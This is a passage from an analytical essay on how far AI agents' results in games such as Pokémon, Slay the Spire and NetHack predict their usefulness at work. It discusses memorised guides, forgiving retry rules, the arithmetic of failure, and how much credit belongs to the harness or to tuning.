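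The difference is too small to rely on. If the best players actually won 93% of their runs in the sequel, their odds would have risen only 2.3 times, less than Astra's. These players had also had less time to learn the sequel. But if Astra's wins in the original had come mostly from memorised advice about that game, its results in the sequel should have been far worse. Mantell and Stewart are similarly cautious, concluding that the scores on the original "didn't come solely from prior knowledge".

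However, a sequel is a weaker test than a new game. Slay the Spire 2 keeps the basic rules and some of the characters, so a model that understands the original starts with a large advantage. Players had also been writing about the sequel for months before Astra came out, and some of that text may be in Astra's training data.

An experiment from the month of the sequel's release avoids this second problem. The blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes giving the game state as text to two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They played four games as the Necrobinder, a character new to the sequel, and never beat the first boss. Much of this character's strength comes from a skeletal companion who absorbs damage and makes one of the attacks stronger. The models were given an explanation of this on every turn, but neither built its strategy around the companion.

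Opus 4.6 did much better with the Ironclad, a character from the original game. It got past the first boss and reached the second, a sandworm that was not in the original. The sandworm started a countdown, and Opus had cards that would extend it. Opus chose not to play them to find out what happened at zero, and its character died when the countdown ended.

The blogger concludes that Claude plays well when a situation resembles its training data and badly when it doesn't. But this is based on only a handful of games, and the Ironclad is a simpler character than the Necrobinder, which could explain part of the difference. The conclusion may have been right about the Claude models of March 2026, but it is too pessimistic about the best models since. Six months later, Astra was winning a third of its runs at the hardest setting. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which uses puzzles that are new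 to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra isn't the only model to succeed in an unfamiliar game. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 solved a text adventure that a blogger had written from scratch to test new models. The player has to find three keys and get past a rotating room. This is modest evidence, because the dungeon has only ten rooms and the blogger had been writing about the benchmark online since April. Still, it shows that a current model can sometimes solve a small game that doesn't have hundreds of fan-written guides.

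### Workers rely on prior knowledge too

Defenders of game results can reply that prior knowledge is also useful at work. An accountant relies on tax law she has already studied, and we don't consider that cheating. A model that has read a lot about a field has the same advantage, and a test that removed all such knowledge would understate how useful the model is.

The reply is right about general knowledge of a field, which helps a worker with cases they have never seen. In Pokémon, for example, knowing that water attacks do extra damage to rock creatures is as useful in most fan-made games as it is in Red. But knowing that the Saffron City guards want a drink helps with only one obstacle in one game.

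A programmer's knowledge divides in much the same way. She takes what she knows about the programming language and its common mistakes from one employer to the next, but she doesn't know in advance which line of a company's code is causing a new fault. If she did, fixing the fault would show very little about her skill at finding faults. An agent that finishes Pokémon Red has had both general knowledge and specific answers to help it, and its result alone doesn't show how much of each it used.

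Some jobs resemble a game with a published walkthrough. Thousands of people have described how to install a popular program or fill in a standard form, and an agent that remembers their instructions can follow them. Contamination has little effect on the accuracy of a forecast about such work, because the agent will have the same advantage on the job. The forecast goes wrong when the work has no published solution, as with an undiagnosed fault or a question that nobody has researched.

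An employer can also give the agent a manual. With good instructions, a model may do well at a task it has never seen, much as Fable 5 did well in FireRed with the instructions already in its weights. But whoever writes the manual must first know the solution.

In NetHack, a roguelike from the 1980s, an agent can have a lot of help without having the answer. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, which he believes is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra had access to the game's source code, which contains every rule. But the dungeon is different in each game, so Astra could not look up where to walk next. A programmer reading the source code of an unfamiliar program is in a similar position.

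Kenny chose NetHack because, in his experience, a model can explain a rule well and then fail to use it. In January 2026 he had watched several models struggle with the game, which is among the most thoroughly documented, because they could not act on what they knew. A win in NetHack is therefore better evidence about work in a documented field than a win in Pokémon Red, where knowing the game includes knowing the route.

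Researchers at Alaya Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave an agent a library of tactical rules for recurring situations. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the agent won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty with the library, and three of ten without any stored knowledge. With so few games, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the difference is real, the rules helped the agent as a training course helps a worker, since they cover how to handle a type of fight rather than how to win a particular run.

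Knowledge of a field helps an agent only if it can tell when that knowledge applies. The Claude models that played the Necrobinder kept refusing new cards because they wanted a small deck. Keeping the deck small is sensible advice for later in a run, but the starting deck is weak and needs better cards. Someone who had read about the game without playing it might make the same mistake. If a model had memorised a game's best moves, the game would not reveal this weakness, because the model could copy the right move without judging whether the advice fits.

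Most jobs also require local knowledge, such as where a team keeps its files and which colleague can approve a payment. Models don't learn this in pretraining, because it isn't public, and a new employee usually learns it in the first few weeks. In Team Rocket Edition, the route back to the Pokémon Center was this kind of knowledge. Fable 5 had seen the building and later had a reason to return, but it couldn't find the way. In FireRed it would have had much less need to learn the map, so a successful run there is weak evidence of how the same agent would cope in its first weeks on a job.

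## Do forgiving rules and unlimited retries let a weak agent win?

An agent that has memorised the way to Saffron City still has to walk there and win the fights along the road, but Pokémon lets it try as often as it likes. In 2025, a LessWrong commenter argued that this allows an agent to "fail upwards" through the whole game. A player can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a boss, so the story can only move forward. Each step requires winning a fight or finding the way through a maze, and these problems are fairly self-contained. An agent with a decent chance at each will eventually solve them all.

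The commenter concluded that Pokémon tests whether a model can solve many small problems one after another, but not whether it can work out which small problems lead to a distant goal. The game's designers, in the commenter's view, have already done that part. The commenter wrote that even a complete win by Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not have changed their position.

If this is right, finishing Pokémon overstates how well an agent would handle a long task in which mistakes are expensive.

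### What a player can lose in Pokémon Red

The rules mostly support the commenter. A player whose whole team faints in battle wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited, with a healthy team and half their money gone. They keep their badges, items and creatures. The creatures keep the experience points they earned before fainting, so a player who loses to the same gym leader several times may come back a little stronger each time.

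Some losses are permanent. A player can release a Pokémon or throw away a useful item, and a few rare creatures appear only once. But a player can finish the game without the rare creatures, and can't throw away items that the story requires.

Players are most likely to get stuck by running out of money. Other trainers pay the player only once, and the Safari Zone, a park where the player has to find the technique for crossing water, charges an entry fee. A player with no money and nothing left to sell could get stuck there. But they would have to waste a remarkable amount of money first, far more than ordinary players do.

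The end of the game is less forgiving. The player has to beat the Elite Four and the champion in a row, without going back to a Pokémon Center, and losing to any of them means starting again with the first. An agent that wins each fight 90% of the time beats all five on 59% of its attempts. At 50% per fight, it succeeds on about 3%, and at 10% it would need 100,000 attempts on average. The agent can still leave and train its team until its chances improve.

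These rules let players win despite a lot of bad play, as a 2014 experiment showed. Thousands of viewers of the stream Twitch Plays Pokémon controlled a single character by typing button presses into a chat at the same time. The character often walked in circles, and the crowd released several of its Pokémon by accident, but it still finished Pokémon Red in 16 days. Many viewers knew the game well and discussed what to do next, so the crowd was closer to an expert with poor control of the character than to a weak agent.

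### A hundred stages in a row

Arithmetic shows how much difference retries make. Suppose an agent must clear a game's 100 stages in order, and clears a stage with probability *p* on each attempt.

If an agent gets only one attempt at each of the 100 stages, a *p* of 90% gives it a 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, chance of finishing the game. With unlimited attempts, it is certain to finish, but so is an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time. A stage takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the better agent needs about 111 attempts to finish and the worse one needs 1,000. A chart that recorded only which agents finished would show no difference between them.

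Most tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *q* of ending the run for good, and let *s* be the chance that the agent eventually clears a given stage. The agent may succeed at once, with probability *p*. Or it may fail and survive, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which puts it back where it started with the same chance *s*. So

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*s*

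and solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The chance of finishing the game is *s* multiplied by itself 100 times. The table shows it for three agents.

| Chance that a failed attempt is fatal (*q*) | *p* = 90% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (unlimited retries) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 41% |
| 2% | 80% | 14% | 1 in 15 million |
| 100% (one attempt per stage) | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

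Even a small chance that a failure is fatal is enough to separate the agents, because the weaker ones fail much more often. If no failure were fatal, the 90% agent would fail about 11 times before finishing the game, and the 10% agent about 900 times.

Because Pokémon is so forgiving, we can judge an agent better by how many attempts it needed and what they cost than by whether it finished. For example, o3 and GPT-5 both completed Pokémon Red, but GPT-5 took about a third as many steps. Differences in their harnesses may explain part of that gap. Developers could also report how many battles the agent lost and how much they paid for the model's output.

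### Retries don't help an agent that repeats its mistake

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but for language models they often aren't, because an agent that has written a false belief in its notes will read it again before the next attempt.

In *The Blackout Strategy*, Mills describes a case from the early days of Claude's public stream. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exploring the cave Mt. Moon when its whole team fainted, and it woke up at the last Pokémon Center it had visited. It assumed, for no good reason, that this building was on the far side of the cave. It added Mt. Moon to its list of completed goals and looked for a road to the next city, Cerulean, which it could reach only through the cave.

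Whenever Claude wandered back into Mt. Moon, it thought it had gone the wrong way and let its team faint on purpose, expecting to wake up on the Cerulean side. It did this at least eight times in a row and kept a strategy document about it. The harness also used the model as a critic, meant to catch Claude's mistakes, but the critic agreed that Claude had already cleared the cave.

The game's forgiving rules made this loop possible. Each loss halves a player's money, so eight in a row would leave 1/256 of it if the player earned nothing in between, but Claude could carry on without the money. If the penalty for losing had been harsher, Claude might have had more reason to question its plan. A person would probably have noticed after the second or third time that the building was on the wrong side of the mountain.

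Claude eventually got out of Mt. Moon. Mills says it took a little under three days, compared with a little over three days in an earlier streamed run with a simpler harness.

The same thing happened to later models. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reported that Claude was in its second week in Silph Co., an office tower occupied by the game's villains. The item it needed was lying on the floor, but Claude had decided it wasn't a floor item, so it walked past items without picking them up. *On Getting Unstuck*, an essay about Claude's eventual win, attributes many of these delays to Claude's habit of writing down wild guesses and then treating them as facts.

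A single false belief of this kind can take up more attempts than all of an agent's ordinary failures. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 99 stages on any attempt, but a false belief cuts its chance to 0.1% at one more stage. It will need about 110 attempts to pass the 99 stages and about 1,000 to pass the remaining one. The months Claude Opus 4.6 spent on the boulder puzzles of Victory Road fit this pattern.

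So a weak agent is less likely to win Pokémon through repeated retries than the rules suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had unlimited retries and still stalled. According to *On Getting Unstuck*, a Claude model finished the game only after later versions had improved at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision. The harness no longer had a critic by then, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, so the later model had to catch more of its own mistakes.

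A completed run is therefore some evidence that an agent can give up a false belief, or that it forms few serious ones. That matters at work too, but an employer also needs to know how long the agent takes to notice its mistake, and a badge count doesn't show that.

### Games in which a loss ends the run

A roguelike removes most of these second chances. In Slay the Spire, health lost in one fight is still missing in the next, so even a fight the player wins can do lasting harm. An agent that relied on failing repeatedly until something worked could not reach GPT-6 Astra's 98% win rate at the original game's base difficulty.

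Other games punish mistakes gradually. In Earthborne Rangers, the board game Epoch AI uses to test whether models learn from practice, one deck of cards serves as the player's health, time and resources. Damage removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who blunders can continue but has less time left to recover. The agents in Epoch AI's report on the benchmark managed their decks badly.

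Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, ran the Slay the Spire 2 experiment with the library of tactical rules to study how memory affects an agent's play. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the game state as text and never saw a running log of its earlier decisions. Before each major decision, the harness wrote a new prompt with some or all of these parts:

- fixed instructions
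- the current situation and the available actions
- relevant rules of the game
- summaries of earlier runs
- "skills", which are pieces of tactical advice for particular kinds of situation

They ran ten games in each of five set-ups, all at the lowest difficulty and with the same character. The agent couldn't add to its memory between these games.

| Set-up | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no skills or summaries | 3 |
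| Fuller prompt, no skills or summaries | 4 |
| Fuller prompt, skills written by people | 6 |
| Fuller prompt, skills filled in from templates | 6 |
| Fuller prompt, skills written by people, summaries of earlier runs | 6 |

Part of the rise from three wins to six may come from the fuller prompt, so comparing four wins with six is a fairer test of the skills. Even for the gap between three and six, Cheng and colleagues calculate that if the two set-ups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 37% of the time.

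Because a loss ends the run, small differences in reliability greatly change the win rate. A full run covers about 50 floors. If every floor were equally dangerous, an agent would need a 97.6% chance of surviving each one to win three runs in ten, and a 99.0% chance to win six in ten. In Pokémon, a difference that small would hardly change how long an agent takes to finish.

In the real game, some floors are more dangerous than others. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier game-playing program that made only 7% of its decisions in the final boss fight but suffered 59% of its losses there. An agent can make hundreds of good moves and still lose the run because of a few bad ones.

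Weaker models did much worse than Gemini in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each played five games with a store of skills and summaries built from Gemini's games, and five without it. Both lost all ten games. An agent with a true win rate of 25% would lose ten in a row about 6% of the time, so both models' true win rates were probably lower than that. In a game with unlimited retries, all three models might have finished eventually, and a record of wins alone would not have shown the gap between them.

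The researchers also ran a second test, in which the agent moved up one difficulty level after a win and retried the same level after a loss. When the agent could update its memory between runs, it attempted levels as high as 6 to 8, out of a maximum of 10. Without these updates, it got no further than levels 2 to 4.

This suggests that memory of earlier runs helps, but the "fail upwards" problem applies here too. The figures show the highest level the agent attempted, and a single win at level 7 is enough to attempt level 8. An agent that starts at level 0 and wins half its games at every level needs about 16 runs to reach level 8, and one that wins a tenth still gets there in about 80. The researchers also played different numbers of runs in different series, so some of the gap could come from having more attempts. Win rates at each level would show much more clearly how much the memory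 helped.

Even in the original Slay the Spire, Chen and colleagues explain, a player can quit in the middle of a fight and restart it with the same random outcomes. A player who does this repeatedly learns which cards will come up in the first turns. Anyone reporting a win rate should therefore say whether the agent was allowed to reload. Chen and colleagues did not allow it in their main results.

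An agent can also fail many times in training, before the runs that are scored. AlphaDefect is a set of neural networks, each trained only to play one character in Slay the Spire 2. At the hardest difficulty, the networks won 62% to 77% of their runs, depending on the character, even without look-ahead search. The best language models had won up to 35%, on an earlier version of the game. But the network for one character, the Defect, had made 6.7 billion decisions in training, equivalent to more than eight million full runs at about 800 decisions each.

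All this practice carried over to the released game because the networks had trained on the game's own code. They won 645 of 866 livestreamed runs, almost exactly the 642.5 that Chen and colleagues expected. Hardly any job has such an exact copy to practise on, so an agent may have to make some of its mistakes while doing the real work.

### Which work allows another attempt

Defenders of Pokémon as a test can reply that a lot of real work is forgiving too. When a programmer's code fails a test, she loses a few minutes fixing it and running the test again, and she can go back to an earlier version if she makes things worse. Pokémon is a reasonable model for such work. A roguelike could even understate how useful an agent would be, because a mistake that the agent could fix on the job can end a run in the game.

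But the programmer only tries again if she knows that something is wrong. Failure is hard to miss in Pokémon, because the player doesn't get the badge or the door doesn't open. Software can look finished when it isn't. A March note by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 programmed text versions of Slay the Spire and another card game, Balatro. The evaluator judged them mostly playable but somewhat broken. A later look revealed further problems, mostly ones that might take a while to surface or that only an experienced player would spot. This matched the evaluator's general impression that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination.

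That is one person's impression, but the arithmetic shows why hidden faults matter. The same formula applies if *q* is the chance that a failed attempt passes the tests anyway. Suppose a program has 100 parts and *q* is 2%. An agent that gets a part right on half its attempts will deliver a program with no hidden faults only 14% of the time, even though it can retry whenever a test fails. Better tests would help this agent as much as better programming would. If the tests missed only 0.1% of failures, the 14% would rise to 90%.

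Some work allows no second attempt, even when the failure is obvious. An agent can't retrieve a confidential file it emailed to the wrong customer, or restore a company's records after deleting the only copy. Chen and colleagues say that logistics, investment portfolios and the planning of medical treatment require hundreds of connected decisions, where a single mistake can ruin the outcome and feedback often comes only at the end. They consider Slay the Spire 2 a cheap and safe place to study such problems, but they haven't tested whether an agent that wins the game would also plan medical treatment well.

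The same job can include both kinds of work. An agent that maintains an online shop can try a hundred changes on a private copy of the website, but one wrong command may permanently damage the live customer database. For the website changes, an employer would mainly want to know how many attempts the agent needs and what they cost. For the database commands, the employer needs to know how often the agent gets them right the first time, and a completed game of Pokémon provides almost no evidence of that.

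Employers can make a job more forgiving by keeping backups, limiting the agent's access, and having a person approve every payment and deletion. But approvals take that person's time, and an agent that fails 900 times before finishing a project would need a lot of it.

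## How much of the result belongs to the harness, and are showcase games tuned for?

Employers change the harness around an agent when they add backups and approval steps. People who run game-playing agents change it too, by labelling the screen, writing pathfinders and adding a second model to catch mistakes. Sceptics say the developer then deserves part of the credit for a win, so the result overstates what the model can do. But a game result can also understate how useful an agent would be at work, if the developer withholds help that the agent would have there.

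### The Claude and Gemini streams

By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon Blue as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in Pokémon Red, in about a third of the actions (68,000 against 215,000). *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compares the two models' harnesses. Both supplied advice on how to play, a marked-up screenshot, some game state, a place for notes and a second copy of the model that offered criticism. The table shows the main differences, and its details of the game state come from Karten, Grigsby and colleagues.

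| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Screen labels | Coordinate grid, with colours for passable and impassable tiles | More detailed text labels |
| Text minimap | None | Yes |
| Game state | Location, walkable tiles, condition of the team | Positions of objects, type of each tile, whether the character can enter it |
| Pathfinding | A tool that walks to a chosen spot on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes |
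| Critic | "Critic Claude" | "Guide Gemini" |
| When the developer changed the harness | Before the stream began | During the run |

The labels and the text minimap gave Gemini a clear advantage, because neither model could read the screen well. The pathfinders are harder to compare. Claude's was arguably better, according to the post, since Claude only had to name a spot and the tool took the character there. A commenter objected that the spot had to be on the screen, so Claude still needed to know roughly which way to go. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route across half a map if Gemini had already explored the ground. Claude spent all day in a maze that the commenter thought Gemini's pathfinder could probably cross in one or two turns.

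Joel Zhang, the independent developer of the Gemini stream, added this pathfinder on 14 April, in the middle of the run. It was a copy of Gemini instructed to run a breadth-first search by reasoning alone, checking every tile one step away, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reached the goal. Gemini used it to solve a maze in the Rocket Hideout, the base of the game's villains. Zhang also tried telling Gemini to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway.

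Zhang said he gave Gemini no walkthroughs. The closest he came was to mention that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key, which was a bug in the original game. He also asked viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark for how well an LLM can play Pokemon". When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he credited a better framework. He had built that framework, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he was well placed to know how much it helped.

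Another commenter replied that nobody had claimed the stream was a rigorous test, and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was still an achievement. That is a good defence of the stream as proof that something is possible, but it doesn't help anyone rank the two models. Some Google employees had promoted the result as a win for Gemini.

Gemini's second run, with the finished harness, took half as long as the first. Google notes that the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the agent went through a difficult optional cave it had skipped the first time. We therefore can't tell from these two runs how much of the saving came from the harness and how much from the model.

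### Three models on nearly the same harness

*Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, using nearly identical set-ups based on David Hershey's public harness. Each model needed its data in a different form. Claude read the game state well when it came as the result of a tool call. o3 often overlooked it there, so it received the game state in an ordinary message instead. Gemini needed all the text in one piece, followed by the screenshot. Giving every model an identical harness may therefore still favour one of them.

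No model clearly won. o3 recalled how the game begins and reached the choice of a first Pokémon about as fast as possible. It then misjudged the position of the Poké Balls on the table by two tiles and spent hundreds of actions on that mistake. Claude had the worst vision but was the quickest to abandon a wrong assumption. The tester wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude when both used the same harness, although Gemini had got almost twice as far on the two streams.

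These trials were short and informal, and the tester kept changing the prompts and tools, so a moderate difference between the models could easily have gone unnoticed. The trials are more useful as a record of which kinds of help worked.

One line of text giving the character's current location mattered a great deal. The models made up a location when the line was missing, and they often argued that it must be wrong when it was there, until the prompt told them to trust it absolutely. A critic helped on balance but sometimes repeated the player's false beliefs. Letting the models draw their own text maps probably did more harm than good, and Claude rarely used the pathfinder.

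The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the tools. The harness coloured the tiles Claude had already visited, but this made little difference at first. Claude used the colours better when the prompt told it to do a "depth-first search", a programming term for following one path to its end before trying the next.

The same tool in a harness can help one model, mislead another and go unused by a third, so a harness doesn't add a fixed amount of ability that a critic could subtract from the result.

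### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge in the second half of 2025, a competition meant to make comparisons fairer by having everyone play the same stretch of game under the same rules. An agent plays Pokémon Emerald from the start until it beats Roxanne, the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. It sees the screen and some of the game state, such as its team's levels and health, but not the state of puzzles or the position of moving obstacles. The game keeps running while the model thinks. The organisers rank agents by how many milestones they reach, and rank those that finish by how long they took.

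Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished. The table shows some of their times, alongside times for human players and for two models that the organisers ran on their own harness.

| Player | Method | Minutes to the first badge |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | | 18 |
| Heatz (1st place) | Neural networks trained on this route | 40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | Neural networks trained on this route | 75 |
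| Average human player | | 82 |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with a game-specific harness | 89 |
| Deepest (5th) | Language model with a game-specific harness | 124 |
| Organisers | Gemini 3 Flash | about 144 (mean) |
| Organisers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 385 to 1,245 |

The winning entry made impressive use of a large language model as a programmer, but it's poor evidence of how well these models play, because the model didn't choose the moves. Heatz had it split the route into small goals and write a script for each. When a script failed, the model revised it using a log of what had happened. Heatz then trained neural networks to imitate the working scripts and improve through practice. The networks found shorter routes and learned to skip unnecessary battles.

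The teams that did let a language model play gave it a lot of help specific to this game. Anthonys wrote separate instructions for seven phases of the route and took a map of walkable tiles from the game's memory. Deepest avoided hidden map data, but supplied pictures of buildings the model would have to find and a guidebook covering where to meet its rival and which first Pokémon would do well against Roxanne. The standard protocol fixed the course and the timing, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each team engineered its agent.

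To compare the models themselves, the organisers ran five on the same harness. Its central agent kept a plan and called on helpers to fight battles, solve gym puzzles, check whether a goal was complete, and work out why the agent was stuck. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always finished, but took between 6 and 21 hours and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 was in between. Differences in tools can't explain these gaps, because every model used the same harness.

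They may partly come from the game running in real time, though, which gives a model that thinks quickly an advantage over one that thinks carefully. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. Among the competitors, Deepest came fifth on time with only 649 actions, while Heatz used 1,608. An employer whose agent talks to customers on the phone would care about time, but the number of actions or the cost may be a better guide for an agent that works overnight.

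*SpeedrunBench* also compares models within one benchmark, by how many frames of Pokémon Blue they take to earn the first badge. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. At the Game Boy's 60 frames a second, that is about 45, 79 and 133 minutes of game time, compared with a human record of about 11 minutes. A chart of badges would have shown these three models as equals. The open model Kimi K3 never got past the Pokédex, an item the player receives early on.

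The organisers of the PokéAgent Challenge also tried models with almost no harness. The models wandered aimlessly, repeated failed actions and completed about 0% of the course. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that models needed a harness to make any progress. That is no longer true of the best models, since Claude Fable 5 has finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness.

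A more lasting result came from testing Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the harnesses in which programmers use these models at work. The organisers connected them to Emerald, with tools for pressing buttons, reading the game state and finding paths. The agents kept making false assumptions about how far they had got, and they lost track of what they were doing over thousands of decisions. The same underlying models did well with the game-specific harness, so a good score there would have been a misleading guide to how coherent the same model would be over thousands of steps in Claude Code.

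### Jev and the list of options

In September 2026, two projects used a harness to get much more out of a much weaker player, a model called Jev from the company TypeSafe. A program gives Jev a situation and a list of options, and Jev picks one. It doesn't hold conversations or write plans. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev finished the game in under a week, according to its developer.

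When Jev reached a dead end, a capable model, Claude Opus 5, revised the harness, and the project's changelog grew to 474 entries. In the other project, a version of Jev that chose buttons directly never left Pallet Town, where the game begins.

Neither project was a controlled experiment, but the contrast is easy to understand. A player who picks buttons has to work out where to go and how to get there, while one who picks from a list such as "enter the gym" or "heal the team" can leave most of this to the program that wrote the list. If the list holds four options and one of them advances the story, a player choosing at random will pick it a quarter of the time, and Pokémon allows as many attempts as the player needs. A developer could test what Jev added by running the finished harness again with random choices. If random choices also win the game, Jev contributed very little.

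A blogger's poker test gives some reason to expect this. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave Jev a straight (five cards in sequence) and told it exactly which cards its opponent held. The opponent had a flush (five cards of one suit), which beats a straight. All five times, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had left, even though the harness had already done the arithmetic. A beginner with a list of poker hands would have got it right. This is a single poker situation, though, and Jev may judge Pokémon battles better.

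The run with 474 changes is better evidence about Claude Opus 5 than about Jev. Opus noticed where Jev was failing, changed the software around it and got it to the end of a long task. Some programmers do similar work for a living. A headline that credits Jev overstates Jev's ability and draws attention away from Opus, which did the harder work.

### One model, two scores on one day

The harness's effect is easier to separate from the model's in GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one adapted to its provider. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both scores on the day Astra launched. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

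The model was the same with both harnesses, so better training can't explain the 37-point gap. Prior knowledge of the puzzles can't either, because it would have helped equally in both cases. Astra could evidently solve almost everything in the test, but with the standard harness it often failed or was inefficient.

The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for a ranking. But a customer who gives Astra long tasks through OpenAI's own software would probably have similar help with context, so the lower score may be too pessimistic for that customer. Better context management should also be useful in other tasks, unlike a guidebook to Pokémon Emerald.

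Nvidia researchers found a gap similar to OpenAI's, raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that managed its memory and supervised its work, according to the machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch article in SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is* (2026). If these scores are comparable with Astra's, Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points when both use plain harnesses, but the lead disappears when each has a harness made for it, so a ranking of models can depend on which harness the tester picks.

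### An agent that edits its own harness

All this assumes that someone other than the agent builds the harness. *Continual Harness* lets the agent revise its own system prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory as it plays, starting from a basic version of each. From time to time, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the run, checks what the agent has learned about the game, and edits any of the four parts. The run then continues from the same point.

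When an agent solves a puzzle after many failed attempts, the Refiner can save the sequence that worked as a skill for the agent to use on similar puzzles. Karten and colleagues later tested the method on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and found that 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills.

The approach grew out of Zhang's Gemini stream. At first, Zhang edited the harness himself. By the time Gemini finished Pokémon Crystal without losing a battle, the model was doing much of this work, such as writing out truth tables for puzzles and turning loopholes into reusable routines. One of the authors, writing for Karten and colleagues on Hacker News, concluded that acting in a world over a long period is "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem".

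The evidence doesn't show that the harness accounts for the whole result. Five models played Emerald on the same harness, and their times ranged from just over two hours to more than twenty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stalled on Anthropic's stream despite having a critic, while Opus 4.7 finished without one. A model also has to be good enough to write a useful harness. Gemini's edits to its harness show both that the harness matters and that Gemini had become better at building one.

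When the agent writes its own tools, sceptics have less reason to credit the developer for the result. The agent can still write down things it remembers from pretraining, so the method doesn't solve contamination. It can also save a false belief as a skill, which could cause errors every time the agent uses it. Karten and colleagues say their next step is stronger checks on the evidence behind each edit.

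The method has already spread beyond games. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a general agent harness that includes it. The agent can add, change or delete notes, skills and descriptions of helpers, and the harness records the reason for each change and can undo it. The basic instructions and the model's weights stay fixed. An agent that learned to make these changes well in a game would be practising something it could also do in an office.

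### Three kinds of tuning

Critics who say developers "tune" for a showcase game may mean that the developers adjusted the harness to the game, trained the model on it, or announced only the games that went well. Any of these would make a game result overstate how well the agent would do elsewhere, but the evidence for them differs greatly.

Developers do adjust harnesses to games. Zhang did it in front of an audience. Hershey told Engadget that he "spent some ungodly number of hours tinkering" to get an early version of Claude out of the first house and to Professor Oak. The guidebook for Emerald and the 474 changes for Jev are further examples.

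It is usually unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to another game. A developer could find out by freezing the harness and testing it on a different game. Zhang's second run of Pokémon Blue used a frozen harness, but he had built that harness on the same game. Harness tuning explains little of Fable 5's success in FireRed if, as Anthropic says, its harness supplied only screenshots.

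Developers have trained small, specialised networks on games. Besides the two fastest entries for Emerald, one such network beat Pokémon Red in February 2025. Its developers gave it extra rewards for exploring certain places, such as a gym, until it had done what the game required there. Results from these networks don't show how capable a general language model is.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trained their general models on the games they showcase. Engadget reported in 2025 that Claude had no special training on Pokémon, which is evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not trained this way. The report doesn't settle the question for later models, and companies rarely publish their full training data. Records of play can also become training data later, which *Prime Agent* lists as a benefit of keeping them, and months of public streams have produced many such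 records.

Fable 5 played worse in the fan-made Team Rocket Edition, which we would expect whether it had trained on FireRed or only read the guides. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the model's play in a showcase game with its play in an equally old and well-documented game that no company has promoted. Guides would help about equally with both games, so only special training would favour the showcase game.

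The evidence that companies choose what to publicise is mixed. Hershey waited for a model that could make progress before starting a public stream, and Google employees promoted a lead that the stream's developer told people not to rely on. There is no comparable evidence that a company tried many games and announced only the best result. If one did, the effect could be large. With a 20% chance of an impressive run in each of ten games, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

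Pokémon Red makes this kind of selection harder than a new game would. After Anthropic made it a well-known test, the public could see for more than a year that Claude hadn't finished it. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues also list complete runs of Pokémon Crystal and Emerald by several Google and OpenAI models, so success isn't limited to one game. Slay the Spire and Portal don't have such a long public record of failed attempts. For those, a list of the games a developer had tried would be more informative than another video of a win.

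### Harnesses at work

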